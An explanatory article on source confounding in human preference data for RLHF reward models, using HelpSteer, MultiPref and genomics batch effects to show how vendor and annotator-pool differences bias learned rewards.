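# Source confounding in human preference data for reward models

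## How preference labels are collected and turned into a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgments of the models' answers. These judgments are recorded as preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, two responses to it, and a label showing which response a person preferred. Developers use thousands of these pairs to train a reward model, a second model that gives any response a numerical score. They then train the language model to write responses that score well.

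The pairs seldom come from one place. A developer may buy them from several vendors, in several rounds, on prompts from several collections. A pair's source can be its vendor, recruitment wave, prompt collection, dataset, or annotator pool (a group of people recruited in the same way and given the same instructions). Its provenance is the recorded facts about that source, including which model wrote each response. Source confounding arises when the source is related both to what a pair compares and to how people judged it, so that the reward model attributes an effect of the source to the response.

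### One record, from prompt to label

NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets are the clearest public example of how such a record is made, because the company published the data with a description of the work. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) released preference labels for the prompts and responses of an earlier dataset, and *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) explains where those prompts and responses came from.

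More than 95% of the prompts came from ShareGPT, a site where ChatGPT users voluntarily shared their conversations. The rest were proprietary prompts for business tasks such as summarisation. The team removed prompts in languages other than English and most prompts containing code, because the annotators were fluent English speakers in the United States without programming expertise. The team then sorted the remaining prompts into about 1,000 topics, sampled evenly across them, and gave the most complex prompts double weight.

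Each prompt then received two responses from different sources. Three generations of NVIDIA models generated 86.2% of the responses, the open model Mixtral-8x7B generated 7.9%, and people working for the data-labelling company Scale AI wrote the remaining 5.9%. About 29% of the samples were multi-turn conversations, in which an in-house NVIDIA model generated the earlier assistant replies.

Scale AI was also the vendor for the labels and supplied roughly 1,000 annotators. Annotators first rated each response on a five-point scale for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They then chose whether Response 1 or Response 2 was slightly better, better or much better, or used a seventh option if neither response was valid. The researchers left out a tie option to discourage noncommittal answers. Annotators also wrote a short justification.

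The instructions for this comparison ran to several pages and ranked the criteria in order: following the prompt's instructions, factual correctness, formatting, and clarity. If two responses were otherwise equal, the annotator was to pick the shorter one. The buyer chooses such rules, and a pool with a different tie-breaker would have labeled the same close pairs differently.

Three to five annotators labeled each task independently. Wang and colleagues averaged the three labels closest to one another and rounded to a whole number. Suppose four annotators give −2, −2, −1 and 3, on a scale where −3 means that Response 1 is much better and 3 means that Response 2 is much better. The team would drop the 3 and average the other labels to −1.67, which rounds to −2, so the merged label doesn't reflect the fourth annotator's opposite view. If even the three closest labels were more than two points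 apart, the team discarded the task, which removed 10% of the tasks. It also excluded from training the 22% of samples whose average rounded to zero, leaving 7,118 preference pairs.

Before this filtering, the labels had a weighted Cohen's κ of 0.489, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. The figure rose to 0.843 after the team removed outlying labels and disputed tasks, and to 0.878 when the zeros were also excluded. Some of the discarded labels were surely careless, but keeping the labels closest to one another raises agreement whatever the reason for the disagreement. The raw figure of 0.489 is therefore closer to how much the annotators agreed than 0.878, which describes only the labels that were kept.

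In the merged labels, annotators preferred Response 2 in 41.6% of tasks and Response 1 in 36.5%. Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger models may have written Response 2 more often, or that annotators may favour whichever response they read last. The percentages alone cannot show whether this small gap, about five points, comes from the sources of the responses or from how annotators judged them.

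Released preference records include little of this history. The HelpSteer2-Preference release provides the direction of each preference, its strength and the written justifications. The share of responses from each model is reported only for the dataset as a whole, so readers can't tell which model wrote a given response. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a larger successor, used two vendors. The catalogue entry for NVIDIA's *HelpSteer 3* lists both for the dataset as a whole, but readers can work out which vendor labelled a given example because each subset had a single vendor. Most of the remaining information is then lost in training. Lambert observes in *Lecture 8* that almost everyone reduces the labels to "chosen" and "rejected" before fitting the reward model.

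### How vendors deliver, and how little they publish

HelpSteer is unusual in being documented at all. The fullest account of commercial practice is *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook by a practitioner, Lambert (2025). In the edition dated 27 February 2026, Lambert writes that no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods behind it, and that the HelpSteer line is the largest recent release of its kind. Labs normally keep their labelling instructions private. OpenAI published its instructions for InstructGPT, an early RLHF model, in 2022 and later deleted them, but Lambert has since put a recovered copy online.

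Lambert's chapter *Preference Data* describes a typical collection contract. The buyer and vendor first agree on detailed instructions. The vendor plans its workforce weeks or months ahead, and buyers have to book specialists in mathematics or coding well in advance. The data then arrive in weekly batches over perhaps six weeks, and a small contract costs around $500,000. The first weeks are for calibration, and the buyer expects to throw out a larger share of those batches. By the fourth or fifth week, the data should visibly improve the model. Larger efforts go through more rounds, such as the 14 for Meta's Llama 2.

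Developers buying preference data also want the responses to come from their current family of models, since a reward model is most reliable on text like the text it will have to score. Updating the model between rounds changes the responses, and clarifying the instructions changes how they are judged. Pairs from the first and last weeks can therefore differ in both ways, even with the same vendor and contract. It is hard for outsiders to tell how often this happens or how large the differences are, because the contracts and discarded batches stay private.

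### From labels to scores

To turn choices into scores, most reward models rely on an assumption that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each item has a positive strength *p*, and the chance that a judge prefers item A to item B is A's share of the two strengths, *p*(A) / (*p*(A) + *p*(B)). Writing each strength as the exponential of a score *r*, which may be any number, gives the form that reward models use. For a prompt *x* with responses A and B:

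P(A preferred to B | *x*) = σ( *r*(*x*, A) − *r*(*x*, B) ), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

The function σ is the logistic function, which turns a difference of zero into a probability of one half, large positive differences into probabilities near 1, and large negative ones into probabilities near 0. If A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.8, the difference is 1.2, and the predicted probability that a person will prefer A is 1 / (1 + e^(−1.2)), or about 0.77.

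Training adjusts the scores so that the choices people made become as probable as possible. As Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, derives it, this amounts to minimising, over all pairs, the average of

loss = −log σ( *r*(*x*, chosen) − *r*(*x*, rejected) )

In the example, the loss is 0.26 if the annotator picks A and 1.46 if the annotator picks B. The loss is larger for B, and training adjusts the scores more, because the model had given that choice a probability of only 0.23.

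Lambert calls the Bradley–Terry model a useful approximation and "not a law of nature". The formula simplifies by including terms for the prompt and each response but none for the annotator. If 75 of 100 annotators prefer response A to response B, the best-fitting score difference is ln(75/25), or about 1.10. If another pool of 100 splits 60 to 40 on the same pair, the difference is 0.41. A reward model trained on all 200 labels learns a difference of 0.73, which matches neither pool.

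Some versions of the loss also use the strength of the preference. Wang and colleagues multiplied the loss for each pair in HelpSteer2-Preference by 1, 2 or 3, according to whether the chosen response was slightly better, better or much better. When they trained from the same starting model, this raised the score on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 comparisons, from 91.5 to 92.7. But if some annotator pools write "much better" more readily than others, their labels count for up to three times as much as those of annotators who hedge.

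The loss has a further property that decides which effects of a source can reach the reward model at all. Take any function *f*(*x*) that depends on the prompt alone, and add it to the scores of both responses. The difference becomes

[ *r*(*x*, chosen) + *f*(*x*) ] − [ *r*(*x*, rejected) + *f*(*x*) ] = *r*(*x*, chosen) − *r*(*x*, rejected)

and since the loss depends on nothing but this difference, it stays exactly the same. Raising the two scores in the example to 12.0 and 10.8 still gives 0.77. No quantity of preference pairs can therefore fix the overall level of the scores for a prompt. As Wang and colleagues point out in the HelpSteer2 paper, a response with a reward of 4 on one prompt need not be better than a response with a reward of 2 on another.

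If a pool thinks well of every answer, its generosity does not affect the comparisons, because it raises both responses equally and cancels out. A preference for long answers or numbered lists does affect them wherever the two responses differ in length or layout. Generosity does not cancel out for reward models that learn to predict ratings directly, as the original HelpSteer2 models did, so a generous pool would raise their scores.

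After training the reward model, the developer has the language model write responses to many prompts and adjusts the language model to raise the average reward of its responses. A penalty proportional to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the adjusted model and the starting model limits how far the two diverge as the reward rises.

### Batch effects in genomics

Biologists met a similar difficulty when they began to measure thousands of genes or molecules at once. *Basic Microbiome Analysis* (2026) defines a batch as a group of samples that a laboratory processes together, in the same time frame and under identical technical conditions. A batch effect is a systematic difference between measurements that comes from how, when or where the laboratory processed the samples. The cause may be a different day, chip or site, and *Statistical analysis of high-dimensional biomedical data* (Rahnenführer,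 De Bin and colleagues, 2023) also mentions different technologies and technicians. According to *Revisiting batch effect correction* (2026), identical blood samples can yield substantially different molecular data when laboratories analyse them in separate batches.

How much harm this does depends on which samples go into which batch. If a laboratory processes its patients' samples in one week and those of healthy volunteers in the next, a difference between the weeks will look like a difference between patients and healthy people. Rahnenführer and colleagues therefore advise laboratories to assign specimens to batches at random before considering any statistical correction. Laboratories have often not done this. *Covariate balanced allocation of samples to batches* (2026) cites numerous studies in which batch effects were confounded with the variable of interest, including work on data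 from the International HapMap effort to catalogue human genetic variation.

In preference data, the pair of responses corresponds to a blood sample, the label to a measurement, and the source to a laboratory batch. The two sources in HelpSteer3-Preference labelled different kinds of pairs. Scale AI's annotators labelled the general, science and coding pairs, and annotators at another company, Translated, labelled the pairs in languages other than English. Scale AI's labels cluster around "better" for one response or the other, while Translated's cluster around no preference.

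Wang and colleagues suspect that Scale AI may have trained its annotators, explicitly or implicitly, to give stronger judgments. They also say the multilingual prompts may have been easier, so that the two responses differed less. Neither the vendor nor the prompt collection alone explains the pattern. Scale AI also labelled HelpSteer2-Preference, where the labels cluster around no preference. The coding prompts came from ShareGPT, as the multilingual ones did, but their labels show the two separate peaks. Pairs labelled by both companies would have allowed a direct comparison, but the collection plan assigned each subset to one company.

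## What source confounding is, and what it is not

In HelpSteer3-Preference, each labelling company handled a different kind of pair. A causal diagram shows why that matters. Its three points are the source, the comparison (a prompt with its two responses) and the label. One arrow runs from the comparison to the label, because people judge what they read. A reward model is supposed to learn this effect. Another arrow runs from the source to the comparison, because a vendor or prompt collection determines which prompts and responses appear. The last runs from the source to the label, because each source has its own annotators, training and instructions, which affect the label a given pair receives.

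Two paths connect the comparison to the label. One is direct, and the other, which statisticians call a backdoor path, runs back through the source. Source confounding is the presence of this backdoor path. A model trained only on comparisons and labels learns the combined association from both paths.

Source confounding requires the source to affect both which pairs are judged and how they are judged. If vendors judge differently but each receives a random share of the same pairs, their differences spread evenly over all kinds of content. If they receive different pairs but judge alike, there is no source effect to mistake for an effect of content. Similarly, in genomics, a batch effect in a balanced experiment only adds variation, according to *Methods that remove batch effects while retaining group differences*. *Adjusting for Batch Effects in DNA Methylation Microarray Data, a Lesson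 Learned* describes an unbalanced experiment that compared gene activity in European and Asian participants. A reanalysis found that the laboratory had produced most of the European data two years before the Asian data. The gap in dates probably accounted for more than 4,000 of the genes that had seemed to differ between the groups.

In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) describe reward modelling in these causal terms. They treat the prompt and its two responses as a treatment assigned to a labeller, and the label as the outcome. Every labeller has a potential label for each pair they might have seen, but the data include only the label for the pair they did see. There is no confounding if these potential labels are independent of which pair the labeller received. They stress that this independence is an assumption about who scores the texts, not about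 what the texts contain.

A variable associated with both the content and the label is not necessarily a confounder. VanderWeele and Shpitser (2013), in *On the definition of a confounder*, explain that statisticians stopped defining confounders this way because adjusting for some such variables creates bias where there was none. Suppose a vendor marks a job as "priority" if a client's health division ordered it or if a senior annotator will do it. The health division sends mostly medical prompts, senior annotators like longer answers, and the vendor assigns annotators to jobs at random. The priority flag is then associated with both topic and label, but it doesn't influence anyone's judgement. Across all jobs, topic and seniority are unrelated, so comparing medical with casual prompts is sound without adjusting for the flag. Among priority jobs they are related, because casual jobs usually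 became priority through a senior annotator, while many medical jobs did so through the health division. Comparing topics within the priority jobs therefore brings in the effect of seniority.

VanderWeele and Shpitser propose that a variable is a confounder if it belongs to a set of one or more variables where adjusting for the whole set removes the confounding, but adjusting for only part of it does not. They call a variable that reduces the bias without removing it a "surrogate confounder". A vendor's name is often only a surrogate, since the actual cause may be the annotators' training or expertise.

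### Four ways into the Bradley–Terry model

How much damage a source can do depends on where it enters the scores. Write the score that annotators from source *s* implicitly give to response *y* on prompt *x* as

*u*(*x*, *y*) = *c*ₛ(*x*) + *k*ₛ · [ *r*(*x*, *y*) + *w*ₛ · *d*(*y*) ] + *m*(*g*)

Here *r* is the part of the judgement that all sources share, and *d* measures a feature such as detail. The source contributes a general generosity *c*ₛ, a degree of consistency *k*ₛ and an extra weight *w*ₛ on the feature. The last term, *m*(*g*), is whatever advantage goes with the generator *g*, the model or person that wrote the response. The log-odds of preferring A to B, meaning the logarithm of the chance of A divided by the chance of B, equal the difference between the two scores:

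log-odds = *k*ₛ · [ *r*(*x*, A) − *r*(*x*, B) + *w*ₛ · ( *d*(A) − *d*(B) ) ] + *m*(*g* of A) − *m*(*g* of B)

Generosity has dropped out. The other three have not.

A pool's consistency, *k*, multiplies every difference in score. If the shared difference is 0.8, an average pool prefers A 69% of the time, a pool with *k* = 2 does so 83% of the time, and a pool with *k* = 0.5 does so 60% of the time. All three prefer A, so checking only the direction of the labels would miss the difference between pools. But if the consistent pool labels medical prompts and the inconsistent one labels casual prompts, a reward model will learn differences of 1.6 and 0.4, as though people cared four times as much about the answer when the topic is medical. As *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out, the usual way of fitting reward models keeps the score and discards the variation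 in people's evaluations. A learned variance term could recover that variation. The stronger labels from Scale AI's annotators in HelpSteer3-Preference may reflect this kind of difference in scale.

A different criterion can have a larger effect, because extra weight on one feature can reverse a preference. Criteria often have room to differ, as *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) observes that many annotation protocols underspecify how to judge responses, especially when the annotators are domain experts, and leave the reward model to learn the criteria from the labels. The paper's annotators differed from those of another collection, SciArena, in the length and content they preferred. The suggested causes are the annotators, the collection set-up and the responses on offer, which together cover both arrows out of the source.

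Sometimes the difference in criterion is deliberate. Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset has a helpful part and a harmless part. According to Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, annotators judged every pair in the first part for helpfulness and every pair in the second for harmlessness, and the two parts also contain different kinds of prompts. The confounding is complete because each source covers only its own kind of item.

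The generator term matters only if the two responses come from different generators, which varies by dataset. In PRISM, a public collection of conversations with ratings, the first turn offers responses from a mixture of 21 models, while later turns offer two responses from one model. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) compares PRISM with Community Alignment, where all four responses at each turn come from the same model. In Community Alignment and in PRISM's later turns, any advantage common to a model's responses cancels, just as generosity does.

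If annotators see only the text, a generator can influence them only through the text, and the difficulty is identifying which part of the text explains their preference. Suppose one prompt collection always pairs a newer model with an older one. The newer model wins 70% of the time because it is more accurate, but it also opens every answer with a summary. A reward model can fit those labels by giving opening summaries a bonus of ln(70/30), or about 0.85. If the interface also always shows the newer model's answer second, a habit of favouring the last answer read adds to the bonus. MultiPref, another public dataset, is designed to avoid this fixed pairing. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) reports that MultiPref pairs six models in all 21 combinations, including each model with itself, about 500 times each. The pairings on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between two models'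 answers, may reflect some selection.

### Why generosity cancels, and when it comes back

Gene-expression data lack this protection. Hornung, Boulesteix and Causeur (2016), in *Combining location-and-scale batch effect adjustment with data cleaning by latent factor adjustment*, set out the model behind ComBat, one of the most common correction methods. For a given gene, a sample from batch *j* has the value

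value = *α* + *aβ* + *γ*ⱼ + *δ*ⱼ*ε*

where *α* is the gene's base level, *aβ* the effect of the condition under study, and *ε* random noise. The batch contributes a shift *γ*ⱼ and a factor *δ*ⱼ that makes the noise larger or smaller. The shift stays in every recorded value. A preference label records only a comparison made inside one source, rather as if the laboratory had put two samples on the same chip and noted which was brighter.

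The noise factor has a counterpart in preference data. The Bradley–Terry model fixes the amount of noise in a judgement, so a noisier pool appears to have smaller score differences.

Even preference data protects only partly against the effect of the prompt, because, as Kobalczyk and van der Schaar argue, a prompt rarely just adds a fixed amount to the score. For example, the best level of conciseness differs between a summary and creative writing.

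The shift returns when the model is trained on absolute ratings. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) shows algebraically that a squared-error loss on ratings pulls each prompt's average score towards its average rating. If a generous vendor rated the medical answers, the model will learn to score medical answers higher.

The level also matters when developers compare scores across prompts, for example to keep the best-scoring 30% of a large pool of responses for further training. To test how much, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski took six open reward models and 378 HelpSteer prompts with four rated responses each, and subtracted from each score the average score of other responses to the same prompt. This left the rankings within each prompt unchanged, but it changed between 23% and 50% of the 454 selected responses and lowered the selection's average helpfulness by 0.07 to 0.33 points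 on a scale from 0 to 4.

In a second experiment, they trained matched models with and without each prompt's average rating as a target. At the larger of two model sizes, the models trained with the averages selected responses rated 0.118 points higher, even though they were slightly worse at ranking responses within a prompt (75.3% correct against 76.1%). Neither experiment varied the source of the labels. But if average ratings improve selection because they carry information about prompts, a vendor's generosity can affect selection through the same averages. The two are hard to separate in human ratings. In HelpSteer, 26% of the variation in helpfulness ratings lies between prompts, while in HelpSteer2 almost none does. The datasets differ in their responses, raters and rating protocol, and Modrzejewski and Radzikowski could not say which of these was responsible.

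*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) finds no theoretical reason to avoid comparing responses to different prompts, and argues that such comparisons can improve annotation because the responses tend to differ more in quality. An annotator's overall generosity would still cancel out in these comparisons, but generosity that depends on the topic would not.

### Two vendors and two topics

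A small example shows how large an error a difference in criterion can cause. Each pair contains a more detailed and a less detailed answer. Without any vendor effect, the log-odds of choosing the more detailed answer are 0.8 for medical prompts and 0 for casual ones, so people prefer detail in medical answers and have no preference in casual ones. Vendor A's annotators prefer more detail, which adds 0.6 to the log-odds, and vendor B's annotators prefer less, which subtracts 0.6.

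The buyer sends all the medical prompts to A and all the casual prompts to B. The log-odds of choosing the detailed answer are then 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4 for medical prompts and 0 − 0.6 = −0.6 for casual ones, or probabilities of 80% and 35%. The gap between the topics appears to be 2.0, two and a half times the real gap of 0.8. A reward model trained on these labels will also learn that people dislike detail in casual conversation, although the shared preference there is neutral. This can happen even if the training data doesn't identify the vendors, because each topic was labelled by only one of them.

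More labels from the same collection would only make the figure of 2.0 more precise. A topic gap of 2.0 with identical vendors fits the data perfectly, and so does a vendor gap of 2.0 with no difference between topics, or any other two numbers that add up to 2.0. The truth here is 0.8 and 1.2. (The formal conditions for telling the two apart need a treatment of their own.)

Confounding can also hide an effect or reverse it. If the buyer had sent the casual prompts to A and the medical ones to B, annotators would have chosen the detailed answer 65% of the time for casual prompts and 55% for medical ones. The apparent gap would be −0.4, which would wrongly suggest that people want more detail in casual conversation than in medical advice.

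In a crossed design both vendors label both topics, which fills in all four cells:

| | Medical prompts | Casual prompts | Topic gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor A | 80% (1.4) | 65% (0.6) | 0.8 |
| Vendor B | 55% (0.2) | 35% (−0.6) | 0.8 |

Comparing topics within a vendor removes whatever that vendor adds to both, so each row gives the true topic difference of 0.8. Each column gives the difference between the vendors, which is 1.2 for either topic. The second row also provides a check on the first. If A's annotators liked detail only in medical answers, the two rows would disagree, and the buyer would learn that a single correction per vendor was not enough.

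Averaging over the vendors before comparing the topics gives a slightly different answer, even though nothing is confounded in this design. With equal numbers of labels in each cell, the detailed answer wins 67.6% of medical comparisons and 50% of casual ones, a gap of 0.74 in log-odds. VanderWeele and Shpitser note that odds ratios can change on pooling even without confounding. *Rothman diagrams* (2025) shows that the averaged points lie on a straight line between the groups, while points that share one odds ratio lie on a curve, so the average falls closer to no effect. The discrepancy is small unless the groups differ greatly and the effect is large. A reward model trained on the crossed data without vendor information would learn a gap of about 0.74, a far smaller error than in the original collection.

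### Noise, disagreement, shift and shortcuts

Several other problems in preference data resemble source confounding but need different remedies. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the problem would disappear if the buyer had assigned the pairs to sources at random. Source confounding would disappear, apart from chance imbalances.

Random label noise is not source confounding. If annotators press the wrong key in 10% of cases whatever the content, a true preference of 69% becomes 65%, and the log-odds fall from 0.8 to 0.63. These errors weaken the measured preference without favouring any kind of response, so collecting more labels still makes it clearer which answer people prefer. *One Goal, Many Challenges* (Afzali, Afsharrad et al., 2025) models a dataset as a mixture in which most labels follow the preference that the developer wants, and the rest follow a bias towards, for example,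 longer or more harmful answers. Averaging over more labels does not remove this bias, because it depends on the content. The bias becomes source confounding if the share of biased labels differs between sources that cover different items.

Real differences in preference would also remain. In MultiPref, two crowdworkers and two screened experts label every pair, and *Whose Gold?* (2026) uses this to compare the groups. Because both groups judged the same pairs, any systematic disagreement between them must come from the people or their instructions. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar distinguish heterogeneity from confounding using a variable for the user's circumstances or aims. If the variable affects the label but has no connection with the prompt, the result is heterogeneity, meaning that people want different things and a single reward model averages over them. They adopt the existing term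 "hidden context" for such a variable when it is not available to the reward model. Confounding occurs when the hidden context also influences which prompts people judge. The causal diagram does not determine whether a developer should remove a real difference between groups.

Distribution shift is a mismatch between the data a model learned from and the texts it later handles. It can occur with a single vendor and flawless labels, for instance when reinforcement learning pushes a language model towards answers unlike any in the training pairs. Distribution shift and source confounding are easy to confuse when one dataset works worse than another. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) compared several human datasets for post-training language models. HelpSteer3 improved the models steadily as the amount of data grew, while SHP, whose preferences come from the scores of Reddit comments, left them below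 the untrained baseline in every model family. Anthropic's data came from the same distribution as the test and still fell between the two. Restricting the domain did not close the gap, which suggests that a topic mismatch was not the main cause. The labels may not be the only cause either, because SHP's responses are forum comments whatever the topic.

Response-side shortcuts, such as length, can exist in every source at once. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that longer answers are over-represented among the chosen responses in preference datasets, that RLHF greatly amplifies a slight skew of this kind, and that annotators systematically reward flattery. If every pool favours length to the same degree, reshuffling the pairs among pools will change nothing, and adjusting for the source will not help. If only one pool favours length, and that pool labels all the medical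 prompts, the same shortcut is a case of source confounding.

In early experiments for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), reward models trained on a mixture of pairs with opposite preferences tended to rely on spurious cues such as plain-text formatting. This is probably because content predicts contradictory labels poorly, so the models give more weight to incidental features that happen to fit the labels.

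### Three hard cases

Source confounding can arise even with a single vendor if the instructions change midway. For example, a buyer might keep the same vendor and annotators for six weeks but tell them, from the fourth week on, to choose the shorter answer when two are equally good. Because a pool consists of people with the same instructions, this change creates a second pool. If all topics arrive in random order throughout, the labels for every topic reflect a mixture of the two rules, so topic and instructions are not confounded. If the medical prompts come in the first three weeks and the casual ones in the last three, topic is confounded with instructions, as it was with vendor in the two-vendor example, but a record that lists only the vendor's name will show a single source.

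Annotators' judgement can also drift without an announced change. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists annotator drift as a separate problem, alongside verbosity bias and distribution shift, and recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits. Calibration tasks would also help with confounding if annotators received the same ones in every period.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar imagine a population of medical experts and untrained users who write their own prompts and then judge the answers. The experts ask about niche topics, receive answers full of jargon, and like such answers more than other people would. This is confounding because expertise influences both the comparison and the label, even though no buyer assigns work to pools. Assigning prompts to people at random would remove the link between expertise and the comparison.

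Whether the source counts as a confounder depends on what the developer wants to know. If only experts will ask these niche questions, the labels correctly predict what the people asking them will prefer. The labels are misleading if the reward model has to predict what an ordinary patient would want in reply to the same question. If a dataset records each person's pool but not their training, the pool is at best a surrogate confounder, since some people in the general pool may be doctors.

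**Annotators under distress.** In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose that the strain of working with disturbing material for long periods leads annotators to prefer answers that offer immediate emotional validation. In their version of the Bradley–Terry model, the score depends on the rater's state as well as on the prompt and response, and the training data average over the raters' states.

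A large workforce would not necessarily dilute the effect of strain, because the effect depends on the fraction of labels affected. If a fraction *f* of labels comes from raters under strain, and strain raises the probability of choosing a certain kind of answer by *δ*, the overall probability rises by *fδ*. With 20% of labels affected and a rise of 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53 to 47, which adds about 0.12 to the score difference. Shared working conditions leave this average unchanged but make it harder to measure. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and judgements within a group have a correlation of 0.1, they provide as much information as about 48 independent raters.

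All these figures are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present a hypothesis and an audit plan, with no data from raters. The evidence of strain they cite comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, and they acknowledge that direct evidence from preference ranking is limited. Their proposed pilot would put 200 prompts to three successive versions of one open model, Tulu 3 8B, and measure how quickly and how strongly the answers validate the user's feelings. It would test whether the measurements are reliable, but could not show that any rater's state caused the pattern.

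Source confounding is narrower than the usage of some writers, who call it a confound whenever a rater's state affects the label. If strain affected all kinds of pairs equally, it would bias the labels without being associated with what annotators compare. It would be associated with what they compare if a vendor moved people from content moderation to preference ranking and also happened to receive most of the prompts about grief or self-harm. Strain can also arise during the ranking work itself. If a distressing prompt alters a rater's judgement of its own two answers, that is part of the prompt's effect. Distress that carries over to later pairs depends on the order of the work, and it confounds the labels if similar prompts arrive in blocks. To separate these possibilities, a researcher would need each rater's labels in sequence and a history of what that person had seen, and public datasets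 usually lack such histories.

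## How much labels differ between annotator pools and datasets

The most direct test of whether the annotator pool matters is to have two pools label the same preference pairs and compare their labels. Few public datasets allow this. For *Whose Gold?*, which compares MultiPref's screened experts with its crowdworkers, Anik Jha tried four datasets and could use only MultiPref and the human votes for MT-Bench, a benchmark for chat models. The other two were PRISM, where each conversation has a single participant and so no two people judge the same item, and HelpSteer2, whose release contains combined scores without the annotators' identities.

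Each of MultiPref's 10,461 pairs has two labels from each annotator pool, on a five-point scale. MT-Bench has 3,355 votes. Both its authors and outside experts voted on 292 of its items, which gives a second comparison with different people, tasks and models.

### Two pools, the same pairs

A pool of two has a majority only if both annotators agree. MultiPref's two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of pairs, so the "expert label" for those pairs depends on a rule for breaking ties. Depending on the rule, experts and crowdworkers prefer opposite responses on 2.5% to 29.8% of pairs. Jha avoids choosing a rule in the main analysis by keeping only the 2,885 pairs (27.6%) where the experts agree with each other and the crowdworkers agree with each other.

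On those pairs, the two pools gave different labels (A, B or tie) 23.6% of the time and chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. On the 246 MT-Bench items that pass the same test, the figures were 30.5% and 8.5%.

Jha calls the 9.2% a floor because pairs on which both pools agree internally are probably easier. The 2.5% at the bottom of the range does not contradict this, because it counts every split pool as a tie and so divides the same 265 or so reversals by all 10,461 pairs instead of 2,885.

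### How much of the gap is ordinary disagreement

Some of these reversals would occur even if the two pools were identical. Suppose everyone, expert or not, has an 80% chance of preferring response A on some pair. Two annotators then both prefer A with probability 0.64 and both prefer B with probability 0.04. When both pools are unanimous, they pick opposite winners 11% of the time (2 × 0.64 × 0.04 / 0.68²). If the chance of preferring A is 90%, the figure falls to 2%, and at 60% it rises to 43%.

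A reversal rate of 9.2% therefore isn't enough to show that experts and crowdworkers want different things. One check would be to shuffle each pair's four annotators into two mixed pools and count how often the two pools' preferences reverse. *Whose Gold?* doesn't report this check.

Disagreement within a pool mostly has causes other than carelessness. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the individual labels behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2 in *Diverging Preferences*. Annotators preferred different responses on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, leaving out cases where nobody had more than a slight preference. The researchers read samples of these pairs and found that verbosity contributed to the disagreement in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample. Hallucinations and other errors in the responses contributed in 14% and 24%. Other common causes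 were formatting and prompts with more than one reasonable interpretation. Each pool therefore contains a mixture of tastes, which two annotators drawn from it will often fail to represent.

The direction of annotators' choices is better evidence of a real difference between MultiPref's pools. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to mark which response in each pair showed more of a given trait, such as verbosity, and compared these marks with people's choices. Its measure, "strength", is Cohen's κ multiplied by the share of pairs where the comparison yields a clear choice. Strength runs from −1 to 1, and a positive value means that annotators tended to choose the response with more of the trait. The paper also divided each pool's labels into two sets, which shows how much the figures vary within a pool.

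| Trait of the response | Experts (two sets) | Crowdworkers (two sets) | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.30, 0.32 | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.38 |
| More structured formatting | 0.22, 0.23 | 0.25, 0.26 | 0.29 |
| More formal language | 0.10, 0.11 | 0.12, 0.13 | 0.17 |
| More concise | −0.26, −0.27 | −0.31, −0.32 | −0.32 |

Two sets from the same pool differ by at most 0.02, while the pools differ by 0.05 or more on verbosity, a gap too large to be explained by chance. Both pools reward the same traits, but the experts reward them less. On all four traits in the table, the experts' average is between 84% and 88% of the crowdworkers'.

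Such a steady ratio looks more like a difference in consistency (*k* in the earlier formula) than a separate criterion (*w*). If the experts particularly objected to long answers, the ratio for verbosity should differ clearly from the ratio for formal language. Findeis and colleagues suggest that non-experts may follow simpler rules of thumb. Experts may also disagree more among themselves or choose ties more often, and we cannot distinguish between these explanations from the strength figures alone.

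### Why the ranking of models stayed the same

Despite this disagreement, experts and crowdworkers ranked MultiPref's six models in the same order. The two groups of MT-Bench voters also agreed on the order of that benchmark's six models. Disagreements on individual comparisons can cancel out when each model's score is an average over thousands of comparisons.

*Whose Gold?* argues that the result mostly reflects how far apart the models were. Switching pools changed each model's win rate by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points. Two neighbouring models trade places only if the difference between their changes exceeds the gap between them, and that difference has a standard deviation of 2.6 points. The gaps on the MultiPref leaderboard were 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5 points. The pair separated by 0.8 points had a 38% chance of swapping but did not.

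Larger leaderboards have more models in the same range. With ten evenly spaced models, the gap between neighbours shrinks to 2.2 points, each neighbouring pair has about a 20% chance of swapping, and there is an 86% chance that at least one pair swaps. With twenty models, that chance exceeds 99.9%.

For six evenly spaced models the same calculation gives 28%, and Jha is encouraged that resampling the real MultiPref pairs also gives 28%. This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because the real leaderboard is not evenly spaced and its closest pair alone has a 38% chance of swapping by the first method. The probabilities are therefore rough, but the general point depends only on larger leaderboards having smaller gaps.

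Model rankings on one larger leaderboard do vary with who votes. For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain to compare 28 models. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those over 55. In Britain, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one.

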